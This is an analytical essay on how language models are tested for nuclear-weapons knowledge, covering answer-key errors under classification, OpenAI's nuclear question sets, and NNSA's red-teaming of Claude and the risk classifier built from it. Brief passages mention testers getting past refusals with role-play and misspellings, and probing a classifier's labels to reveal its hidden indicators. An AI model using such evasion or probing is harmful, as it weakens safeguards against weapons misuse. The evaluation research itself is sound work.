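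The main problem is establishing the answer key. In most subjects, a tester can ask an expert which answer is right. When the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model, another model graded most of the answers, and then a person "with knowledge of the correct answers" checked them, according to NIST, the American standards agency. Many university professors could check answers about reactor physics, but for some questions about weapons, nearly everyone who could check the answers has had access to classified information. DOE won't check them either, because its reviews for outsiders don't cover accuracy.

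In other subjects, readers who find mistakes in a published test can report them. A cleared scientist who finds one in a nuclear answer key can't report it to the author if he suspects that the point is secret. The mistake then stays in the key and affects the results of everyone who uses the test.

An accurate answer key can also be sensitive. If a test has 87 questions with four options each, confirming the whole key gives a reader who has no idea which options are right 174 bits of information, or two bits per answer. A cleared reviewer could reveal a great deal without naming any question. If he said that about nine of the 87 answers were wrong, readers would know that any given answer had about a 90% chance of being right. On sensitive subjects, then, a tester cannot publish a key that officials have checked.

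### OpenAI's nuclear questions

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* is one of the more detailed examples of testing a model's nuclear knowledge with public information. OpenAI published it in February 2025, when it released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. The card gives results for two sets of multiple-choice questions, both written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer with a fellowship at MIT. One set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on topics relevant to nonproliferation. The other has 87 questions that require expert or tacit knowledge (the kind people pick up from experience), connections between fields, and extra calculations.

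OpenAI used the same questions for at least two other models. The scores come from OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the deep research card, and the GPT-4.5 card (OpenAI, 2025), which came out two days after the deep research card.

| Model | Card | 222 general questions | 87 expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 20 points above GPT-4o | 70% |
| Deep research | February 2025 | 77% | 74% |
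| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About level with o3-mini | 9 points above GPT-4o |

The cards use "uplift" for the gaps between models, which is confusing because in this field the word usually means how much a model helps a person do harm. A model can score 20 points higher than its predecessor on an exam without being more useful to someone trying to do harm.

OpenAI used no classified information or Restricted Data in the test, and it wrote that this limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development. It added that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with DOE. It gave the same caution with its conclusion that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon.

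The 87 questions are also less about nuclear weapons than their title, "Radiological and Nuclear Expert Knowledge", suggests. OpenAI said they covered nine topics, but its list has ten entries, and only two are about developing a nuclear explosive or the material for one. The others concern radioactive sources, sabotage and evading detectors. If the questions were spread evenly over the ten entries, about 17 would concern nuclear weapons. OpenAI gave no scores by topic, so deep research could have done very well on the other questions and badly on the ones about nuclear weapons, or the reverse.

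It is also hard to say whether 74% is high. For a comparable set of biology questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, OpenAI reported that the experts' consensus answers scored 80%, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. It reported no human scores for the nuclear questions, so an average nuclear engineer might get 40% or 90%.

For o1, OpenAI also had nine specialists try to get help with radiological or nuclear weapons from a version of the model without safety training. They held 42 conversations and rated each one for risk. They first rated four High, but other experts lowered those to Low or Medium, which left 32 Low and 10 Medium. Unlike an exam, this method let the specialists follow up on an answer and see where the model got stuck. But the ratings depend on what the specialists knew and were free to say.

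OpenAI had selected the nine specialists for industry and government experience. People with that background sometimes hold clearances, but OpenAI didn't report whether any of the nine did. A specialist who had access to Restricted Data and suspected that an answer contained some could not tell OpenAI whether it was accurate. An uncleared specialist could speak freely but might not recognize a dangerous answer. Reviewers who lowered a High rating may have corrected an overreaction, or they may have known less about that subject than the first rater.

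In April 2025 OpenAI published a joint card for its o3 and o4-mini models, the first under a revised Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring severe risks. The old framework had a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The new one tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The card includes no nuclear test, probably because of this change.

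The three categories were still in place in July 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the new models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for self-improvement. The safety overview at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, lists seven points about the launch, none of them about nuclear weapons. Companies can run tests without publishing them, so the lack of nuclear scores in a card isn't evidence that nobody ran nuclear tests. The February 2025 scores come from a model several generations old, so they aren't a sound basis for estimating what a current model knows.

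### What a score of 74% can mean

A score from 87 questions is an estimate, because a different 87 questions of the same kind would have given a different result. If deep research got 64 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 82%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

The interval for o1's 70% runs from about 60% to 79%, so most of the two models' ranges overlap. Both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat firmer than the overlap suggests, but a gap of only three or four questions could easily be luck. The larger set gives a narrower interval, about 71% to 82% for a score of 77% on 222 questions.

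OpenAI computes its own intervals differently, by having the model attempt each question several times and measuring how much the score varies between attempts. It wrote that this method treats the questions as fixed and can understate the uncertainty for very small question sets. For example, if a model answered the same 64 of the 87 questions correctly on every attempt and always missed the other 23, OpenAI's method would give an interval of zero width around 74%, even though the model could score 65% on 87 new questions.

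Even the wider interval is valid only if Hecla's questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar questions. They aren't, because one person wrote them, and he could only ask about things he knew or could look up. His set probably has few questions on subjects the public literature barely covers. Statistical formulas can't correct for the absence of questions that only someone with classified knowledge would think to ask.

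Multiple-choice scores also include lucky guesses. OpenAI didn't state how many options its nuclear questions have. With four, a model that knew the answer to 65% of the questions and guessed blindly at the rest would score about 74%. Ruling out two implausible options before guessing would raise the score further. In a real conversation, the model has to produce the answer without a list of options.

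Some of these errors make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI described its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or further training might bring out more. Deep research's 74% score also came from the released version, whose safety training could have made it refuse or answer less fully, although o1 scored about the same with and without that training.

### When the answer key is wrong

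The confidence interval does not account for errors in the answer key. In the same card, OpenAI describes a small example of a wrong key, from a test of facts about people. The test counted some of deep research's accurate answers as invented because the key was out of date. For example, a well-known person might have had another child since someone wrote the question. OpenAI could discover this because anybody can check how many children a public figure has.

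Suppose that a tenth of the answers in a four-option nuclear key are wrong, and that the model is really right on a proportion *a* of the questions. On the 90% of questions with a correct key, it earns credit whenever it is right. On the other 10%, it earns credit only if it picks the same wrong option as the key. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, its expected score is

0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*)/3

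A model that is right 82% of the time (*a* = 82%) would score 74.4%, so the test would understate its accuracy by about eight points.

That calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. They are probably related, because the model and the person who wrote the key learned from many of the same books and websites. If one of those books contains an error, both may repeat it, and the test will count the model's wrong answer as correct. The table shows how accurate a model that scores 74% would really be in the two cases.

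| Share of the key that is wrong | Model doesn't share the key's errors | Model repeats every error in the key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 74% |
| 5% | 78% | 69% |
| 10% | 82% | 64% |
| 20% | 92% | 54% |

A model's true accuracy can't differ from its score by more than the share of wrong answers in the key, because only those questions can be misgraded. A tester who could be sure that no more than 5% of her key was wrong could largely trust the score. She may be able to establish this for reactor physics, but for contested questions about weapons she has no good way to estimate the share of wrong answers, and the people who could tell her are bound by the no-comment policy.

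Errors in the answer key can also rank models in the wrong order. If a tenth of the key were wrong, a model that knew every true answer would score 90%, while one that had learned the key writer's mistakes as well as the correct answers would score 100%. A developer who used the test to decide which model needed stronger safeguards would pick the wrong one. This may matter more as models improve, because a larger share of their lost points would come from errors in the key rather than from ignorance.

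OpenAI says that its nuclear questions can't be found online, which keeps models from looking up the answers. This is a sensible precaution for models that browse the web, but it also keeps other nuclear engineers from checking the answer key. Publishing the questions would let experts without clearances find ordinary mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point, though it wouldn't settle the questions on which the public literature disagrees.

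### Accuracy, sensitivity and uplift

A model's score on nuclear questions measures only accuracy against the answer key. It does not measure sensitivity, which is whether the information in an answer is classified or otherwise needs protecting, or uplift, which is how much the answer improves someone's ability to do harm compared with what they could do without the model. A high score therefore does not show that a model is dangerous, though readers often take it that way.

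These can vary separately, as a few invented cases show.

| Answer | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year a famous civilian reactor opened | Right | None | None |
| A secret that a well-known website also happens to contain | Right | High | Small, since the user could have read the website |
| A false yield for a current warhead | Wrong | DOE might still object to it | None, or negative if it misleads |
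| Patient tutoring in textbook physics | Right | None | Possibly real for a beginner |

A tester without a clearance can measure a model's accuracy wherever the public record is good. She can't determine whether its answers are sensitive, because she can't read the guides that define sensitivity. She could try to measure uplift directly by giving two groups the same task, one with a model and one with only the internet, and comparing their work. But judging that work also requires an answer key.

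A tester could choose a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one and has a known answer, but she would then have to argue that skill at one implies skill at the other. A weapons program also needs more than knowledge. OpenAI pointed out that fissile material and the plants that make it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide, so even a large gain in knowledge might not bring a user much closer to a weapon.

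When answers are written out in full, an uncleared grader can check whether each one uses the right units, obeys basic physics, is self-consistent and resembles what she has read. Language models are good at writing answers that pass these checks, whether or not they are true. The grader can easily catch an answer that breaks a law of physics, but when several answers are physically possible and only test data could show which is right, she can judge them only by how convincing they sound.

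Suppose half of a model's answers are right. If an uncleared grader accepts 90% of the correct answers and 80% of the fluent wrong ones, only 53% of the answers she accepts are right. A grader with the classified record might accept 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, in which case 90% of the answers he accepts would be right. More uncleared graders don't help much if they have all read the same books, because they may agree almost perfectly and still accept the wrong answers.

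According to OpenAI, the six experts who used o1 to answer long biology questions found it useful but noticed that it sometimes made up incorrect details. They could report the errors because little in their field stopped them from comparing a model's answers with what they knew, whereas nuclear weapons experts face more restrictions.

### How open scholars judge contested claims

Historians and independent analysts have studied nuclear weapons without clearances for decades, and a tester can use their methods. These researchers give the most weight to declassified records because the people who wrote them had access to classified information, although the records can contain errors and deletions.

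Scholars also look for agreement among independent sources, whose authors couldn't have copied from each other. Suppose a claim starts with an even chance of being true, and each source is right 70% of the time. Three independent sources that agree raise the chance to about 93%. If ten sources agree but nine of them copied the tenth, the chance is 70%, the same as with one source.

Repeated citation makes copied claims look independent. For example, a writer might offer a guess in a book. A magazine repeats it without the word "perhaps", an encyclopedia cites the magazine, and a thesis cites the encyclopedia. In the book's second edition, the writer cites the thesis as support. A reader who counts references will find four, and a chatbot trained on all of them will probably state the claim with confidence. A tester who checks the chatbot's answer against the encyclopedia will mark it correct.

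In other fields, someone who knows a published claim is wrong usually stops it from being repeated by writing to the publisher. If only people with clearances know it is wrong, nobody writes, and the longer the claim goes unchallenged, the more readers will assume that experts accept it.

The best open scholars therefore state how confident they are and why, as Alex Wellerstein did in his post about the Sandia logo. An answer key could also show confidence by listing a probability next to each answer instead of only a letter.

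Suppose the author of an answer key for an 87-question test is 95% sure of 60 answers and 60% sure of the other 27. She should expect about 14 mistakes, 11 of them in the smaller group. She could report a separate score for each group, and readers could rely on the first far more than the second. Dropping the 27 doubtful questions would make the test more reliable, but those are probably the ones closest to what officials worry about.

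### Open benchmarks

Many developers use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a published set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, to test models for hazardous knowledge. It covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but has no nuclear section.

WMDP questions can still appear under a nuclear heading. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon assessed the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It tested hazardous knowledge with 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions from WMDP, which it described as including radiochemical separations. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) used the same numbers of questions under the same heading but did not mention radiochemical separations. Both assessments also included uplift studies with human participants, but a WMDP score is not evidence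 of what a model knows about nuclear weapons.

Other benchmarks cover different nuclear subjects. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) introduced about 1,240 questions on nuclear engineering with yes-or-no, numerical or written answers. Models generally did well on facts and worse on calculation and concepts. Some questions came from experts and existing datasets, and a language model generated others from technical documents. Models also graded the answers. This method works reasonably well for civilian engineering, where the documents are mostly sound and any competent engineer can correct a bad item. If someone applied it to public writing on weapons, the errors in that writing would end up in the answer key.

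A second kind of test measures what a model would advise governments to do. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and had eight models choose among fixed responses. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the researchers didn't need an answer key and the no-comment policy didn't hinder them. They asked every question five times, and all five choices matched on only 43% of the prompts about escalation. Factual answers may be more consistent than policy advice, but testers can't know how consistent they are without asking each question more than once.

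Some researchers grade accuracy and harm separately. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) studied what happens when a model can consult documents while it answers harmful questions. They had a language model write 987 such questions from Wikipedia articles, including 76 on chemical weapons, 304 on explosives and seven on radiological weapons. They had no category for nuclear weapons. One model judged whether each answer matched Wikipedia, and three others judged whether it was harmful.

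When the researchers checked 100 of the accuracy grades by hand, people and the grading model agreed 95 to 96% of the time. This shows that the model could match answers to the reference, but not that the reference was right. A chemist could check a reference on chemical or explosive hazards and publish corrections, whereas someone with access to classified information who checked a nuclear reference could not publish what they found.

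Their results also show why higher accuracy doesn't always mean more uplift. Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, answered 26% of the harmful questions accurately with no documents and 91% when given the article containing the answer. But a user who could find the article would have gained little from the model beyond the time saved reading it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found that the judges flagged fewer answers as harmful than as accurate, so the picture an evaluator gives of the model depends on which measure they report.

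Many safety tests record only whether the model refuses, not whether its answers are accurate. These tests need no answer key, because a grader can recognize a refusal without knowing the subject. An outsider can therefore test nuclear refusals as well as a cleared expert can, if she can tell which questions the model should refuse. OpenAI reported this kind of result for o1, whose released version refused every prompt that the specialists had rated Medium or High.

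Refusal tests can show how hard it is to get an answer out of a model, but not whether the answer would be right. In OpenAI's biology tests before safety training, GPT-4.5 scored 59% on one stage of creating a biological threat and 25% on another. After the training it scored zero on every stage because it refused to answer. Users who get around the refusals may get the earlier model's answers, and outside testers got past some of deep research's refusals with role-playing and deliberate misspellings.

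Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five open models and no commercial ones, because sending their questions to a commercial service would have violated its terms. An independent group that wants to put detailed weapons questions to a leading commercial model may need the developer's permission, and the developer may have agreed with NNSA on its own way of testing the answers.

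## Testing a model with cleared evaluators

Cleared scientists can grade a model's answers against the classified record, which outside testers lack, as long as only authorized people see the grades. NNSA began doing this with a commercial chatbot in 2024. A weapons laboratory had run a similar test on young physicists sixty years earlier.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment by asking two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. "Nth country" was analysts' name for whichever state might acquire nuclear weapons next. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the first two left the following year. The remaining two, David Dobson and Robert Selden, completed their final draft report in December 1966. The National Security Archive (2025), a research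 group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records.

The physicists were supposed to avoid all classified information, but the laboratory gave them clearances. Any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data (RD) under the Atomic Energy Act, so they needed clearances to read their own work legally.

A committee of laboratory staff oversaw the physicists and communicated with them only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the report, explained that this was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". A physicist choosing between two ideas could learn from an expert's reaction, just as a reporter can learn from a badly timed "no comment". The written messages also left a record of everything the committee told the physicists.

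The laboratory ran a hypothetical test of the finished design in April 1967. Dobson later recalled that he and Selden did not learn whether it would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore.

Frank told officials who attended the briefings that two facts were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. Any further detail was Secret Restricted Data. DOE released part of the 1967 report in 1995, after a Freedom of Information Act request, but removed its main conclusions. Those conclusions were still missing when the National Security Archive published its collection in January 2025.

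DOE also removed the bibliography, as the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003) pointed out. Every work in it was public, but the list would have shown which ones were enough. GEN-16 restricts employees' own collections of articles for much the same reason. Reviewers also deleted the physicists' notes on possible security leaks in the open literature.

The verdict alone showed other governments that capable people could get this far without secrets. But it covered a whole design, and a reader who knows that the design worked doesn't know what the many decisions behind it were. Confirmation that one published account is correct would be much more useful to that reader.

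The experiment also measured how far people can get without a chatbot, which is the baseline for uplift. If a few physicists could already design a weapon from library books, a model that only repeats those books mainly saves time. But the result came from one small team, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

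### Claude in a classified environment

In April 2024 NNSA staff began to "red-team" Anthropic's model Claude, meaning they tried to get dangerous answers out of it as a hostile user might. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a pilot program due to run through February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. The company believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment.

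Running the model on a classified system protects the evaluators' questions, which could themselves point to secrets, as well as their judgments. If a weapons scientist typed her questions into the public version of Claude, they would go to the company's computers. On a classified system, she can ask whatever she likes, compare the reply with the classified record, and discuss the mistakes with colleagues. However, she tests only one version while the company goes on releasing others.

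Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found, because the work was sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could do their own testing, so it had presumably received some version of the testers' findings. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, explained why NNSA was suited to the work but did not describe any results. Readers therefore couldn't learn whether Claude's answers about weapons were accurate, whether any contained RD, or how much they would have helped someone.

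### From risk indicators to a classifier

After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic said in August 2025 that NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to receive it. The company did not name the level or publish the list.

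Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels nuclear conversations as concerning or benign. They did not need to know any secrets to build it, because they were looking for signs of what a user was seeking rather than checking whether the model's answers were right.

To test the classifier, Anthropic and NNSA needed conversations with known correct labels. Using real conversations was a problem because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and NNSA had to protect classified information. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300 and reported a company spokesperson's explanation that Anthropic made up the prompts to protect users' privacy. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent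 the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

| Step | What went to NNSA | What went to Anthropic | What stayed where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the model | Access to Claude | Nothing reported | Users' conversations |
| Red teaming | Claude's answers | Findings in some form, unpublished | The classified record that testers compared them with |
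| Risk indicators | Nothing reported | The list | The classified information behind the list |
| Synthetic prompts | Nothing reported | Example prompts | Users' conversations |
| Checking the labels | Test results | Feedback on the labels | Any classified reasons for the feedback |

Anthropic thereby got an answer key that people with access to the classified record had checked. OpenAI's public-information question sets had no such key. But Anthropic's key recorded only whether each prompt was concerning, so it could not be used to grade Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

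### What the test results show

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures measure the classifier's performance, not how much Claude knows or how often it refuses to answer.

The published results don't include the number of prompts of each kind, but simple arithmetic recovers it approximately. Since the classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, all of its errors (3.8% of the total) were concerning prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

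0.052*p* = 0.038

so *p* is about 73%. Rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere from 71% to 75%. With a little over 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and about 80 were benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false positives are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of benign prompts would still flag none of 80 about 5% of the time. Flagging none of the 80 therefore rules out false-positive rates above about 3.7% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1% or 2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 3,000 benign prompts with no false positives.

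The detection rate is better established, because there were more concerning prompts. If the classifier caught 219 of 231, which would fit the published percentages, the 95% confidence interval is about 91% to 97%.

The overall accuracy of 96.2% is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts. The same classifier would have scored 97.4% on equal numbers of concerning and benign prompts. If only one conversation in 10,000 were concerning, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

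These calculations treat the test prompts as a fair sample of what users might write, which they weren't. NNSA's examples and indicators shaped both the classifier and the test, so the two probably share blind spots. If NNSA left a subject off its list of indicators because mentioning it would reveal too much, the classifier would not have learned to detect it and the test would not have shown the gap. Anthropic refined the classifier between rounds and didn't say whether the final figures came from new prompts. If it reused the old ones, the figures probably overstate how well the classifier works.

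People can also confuse the two kinds of error. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported the 5.2% as benign conversations that the classifier had labeled harmful, then corrected this to harmful conversations labeled benign. The second kind of error is more serious because it would let a would-be bomb maker through, while the first would annoy students.

### False alarms in real conversations

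Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, where concerning conversations are much rarer than in the test. Suppose 100 in every million conversations are concerning and the classifier catches 94.8% of them, or about 95. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags the other 999,900. The rate of 100 in a million and the false-positive rates in the table are invented, since Anthropic hasn't published real ones with its results.

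| False-positive rate | Benign conversations flagged | Concerning conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 95 | 49% |

Every row is consistent with a perfect score on 80 benign prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, a reviewer would have to read more than 100 flagged conversations to find one that deserved attention.

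The classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, flagging conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second step it calls hierarchical summarization, in which a system reviews several flagged conversations together to get more context.

A second step can remove most of the false alarms. If it cleared 99% of those in the 1% row and kept 95% of the real cases, about 100 false alarms and 90 real cases would remain, so nearly half of the flagged conversations would be real cases. But the system would miss about 10 concerning conversations in every 100 instead of five.

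Anthropic has weaker evidence that the classifier also catches real cases. Its red teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine testing, and the classifier flagged them. This was a fair blind test, but prompts from professionals trying to sound dangerous may resemble the synthetic prompts more than a careful adversary's would. Anthropic didn't say how many prompts the red teamers sent or how many, if any, the classifier missed.

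Measuring missed cases in real traffic is even harder. In the example, about five of the million conversations are concerning and unflagged, so a reviewer reading unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 190,000 to find one. She would also have to recognize it. NNSA employs the people best able to do so, but Anthropic had designed its procedure to avoid giving them users' conversations. Anthropic relied on its own judgment when it concluded that the Middle East conversations were harmless. That was easy enough with news discussions, but an uncleared reviewer might dismiss a technical question on the edge of a secret subject because she didn't know why it mattered.

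### Why a label gives away less than a grade

NNSA could check the labels without telling Anthropic whether anything Claude had said about weapons was true, because a question about how a warhead works is concerning whether the model's answer is right, wrong or a refusal. Someone who learns that NNSA considers the question concerning still doesn't learn which published account is correct.

A label also usually reveals less information than a test answer. Most labels are easy to guess, since questions about building a bomb are obviously concerning and questions about radiation therapy are not. If a reader can predict NNSA's label 95% of the time, each label gives her about 0.29 bits on average, compared with two bits for the answer to a four-option test question.

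Labels reveal something when they are surprising. If she thought there was only a 5% chance that a subject was concerning, learning that it is gives her 4.3 bits of information and shows her where to look, as the wartime censors' list of secret subjects did for Gerard Piel.

NNSA could reduce this risk by describing broad subjects instead of narrow ones, but broad indicators produce more false alarms. An indicator that covered everything about uranium would reveal nothing, but it would flag many students. Naming a single obscure technical problem instead would avoid almost all of these false alarms, but anyone who saw the indicator would learn that the problem matters. A developer who wants a more precise classifier therefore needs a more sensitive list.

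A classifier can reveal the list of indicators it was built from. Anyone who could submit questions and see the labels could change a prompt a few words at a time until the label switched, and so learn where NNSA had drawn the line. Judging by Anthropic's description, its users don't see the labels, though a user whose account was suspended after a particular question could infer something from that. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would spread a useful safeguard, but every company that received the indicators would also have to protect them.

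Publishing a grade for accuracy would be riskier, even without the questions. Suppose NNSA announced that Claude was right about 60% of the time when public accounts of nuclear weapons disagree. A reader facing five rival accounts, each with a 20% chance of being right, could ask Claude to pick one. If Claude always picked one of the five, its choice would have a 60% chance of being right. NNSA would have turned a public chatbot into a partly confirmed source on every such question, including some its staff had never tested. The Nth Country verdict didn't have this problem, because the design it confirmed was kept secret.

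### What the government told DOE to test

NNSA's work with Anthropic was voluntary, but six months after it began, the White House (2024) required DOE to develop a way to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. The requirement came in a national security memorandum of October 2024, and DOE was to act mainly through NNSA. The system had to support both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used RD. It also had to include automated evaluations, an interface for human red teamers, and the technical and legal means to move companies' models into government facilities securely.

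| Deadline | What DOE had to do |
|---|---|
| 120 days (February 2025) | Seek to develop the testing capability |
| 180 days (April 2025) | Complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, within 30 days of NNSA's receiving it at a suitable classification level |
| 270 days (July 2025), then at least yearly | Send the president an assessment of the findings, any corrective action needed, and the adequacy of the methods |

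The evaluators had to test models as they were and, where appropriate, after further training or other changes that might make them more capable. Testing only the public version can understate the risk, because someone who steals a model or downloads an open one can alter it.

DOE also had to recommend any action needed to prevent the unauthorized disclosure of RD. The memorandum treated a model as a possible source of leaks, but it didn't require DOE to publish anything about those leaks. Agencies had to send test results to the government's AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as protecting classified information allowed. The institute was to tell a developer if its model could significantly harm public safety, but the developer's customers might not learn of the warning.

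AI systems had already shown that they could extract information from redacted documents, so the memorandum's section on protecting secrets directed DOE and other agencies to consider what this meant for declassification. A test of a model's knowledge would miss this risk, because a model that knows nothing secret might still fill in the blacked-out parts of a report by comparing it with other releases, as outsiders did in the Doyle case. Only someone who had read the full report could tell whether the model had guessed correctly.

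The Department of Energy welcomed the assignment. The first new task listed in its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) was to lead the government's nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models. All three deadlines fell during the next administration.

President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with a directive known as NSPM-11. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) objected to the old memorandum's ideological mandates and dependence on single vendors, but not to its nuclear testing of AI models. Even so, DOE's tasks lost their legal basis in the memorandum a month before the second yearly assessment would have been due.

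It is unclear whether the new directive gives DOE a similar assignment. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to the secretary of energy, among other officials. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) lists the agencies with timed tasks as the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Agency, and the government's budget and personnel offices. DOE is not on the list, but a short summary may omit a smaller task. NNSA doesn't need a presidential order to test a model, and it started testing Claude without one. But a voluntary program has no deadlines, and NNSA can drop it without telling anyone.

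### Agreements with other developers

The main government channel for testing commercial models is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, within NIST. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow testing before and after a model's release, including in classified environments, and experts from several agencies can take part (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Including earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, CAISI has arrangements with five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

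CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers often supplied versions of their models with fewer safeguards. Those versions help a cleared tester see what a model would say if someone got past its refusals. The agreements cover national security in general. They would allow NNSA's experts to grade a model's answers about weapons in a classified setting, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done so.

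The government's newest testing program concentrates on hacking. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, directed by the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency (not to be confused with NNSA). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that NSA had a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, but that its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

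The cyber program has a weakness that a classified nuclear program would share. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. Fewer people could check nuclear tests, because most who could find an error work for NNSA or its contractors. A second weapons laboratory could repeat the first one's grading, much as the laboratories review each other's technical work, and neither would have to publish anything.

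On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, NNSA's original partner, with a six-month phaseout (KIOS, *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic*, 2026). The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. By June parts of NSA had lost access to the company's Mythos 5 model (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026).

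It is unclear how Trump's order affected the testing of Claude for nuclear risks. The order was about using Anthropic's products, which arguably doesn't include looking for dangers in them. But NNSA's red teamers need Claude on a government system to test it, and an official who reads the order literally might well remove it. The government would then know less about a model that the public could still use.

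### Models on the laboratories' classified networks

The weapons laboratories have also brought in models to help with their own research. Under a January 2025 agreement, OpenAI was to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised a selective review of nuclear security uses and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. It also expected the agreement to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

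NNSA (2025) announced that by August 2025 Venado was on a classified network and running OpenAI's models for scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI and DOE signed a memorandum of understanding that December. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes shared work on science and computing and tests of how models could be used safely in biology laboratories, but it describes no nuclear-risk tests.

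In June 2026, NNSA announced its first cloud system authorized across the agency to process Secret Restricted Data, which it set up with AWS (NNSA, 2026). The system will house NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up scientific research with AI. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, NNSA head Brandon Williams argued that the government could "no longer set the pace" in AI and had to keep up with industry.

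A cloud cleared for RD is a natural place to test models, and it would provide part of what DOE was asked to build in the 2024 memorandum. But NNSA presented the cloud as a tool for engineering, simulation and data analysis, and its announcements about Venado and the cloud don't include a new program to test models for nuclear risk.

The scientists who use these models will learn something about them even without a formal test. Suppose a Los Alamos physicist notices that a model on Venado correctly answers a question about warheads, though it has never been given a classified document. She can tell cleared colleagues who need to know, and possibly one of OpenAI's cleared researchers. That researcher can't tell uncleared colleagues which answer was right, so the people who train the next model may have only a general warning that this one's answers on some subject reveal too much.

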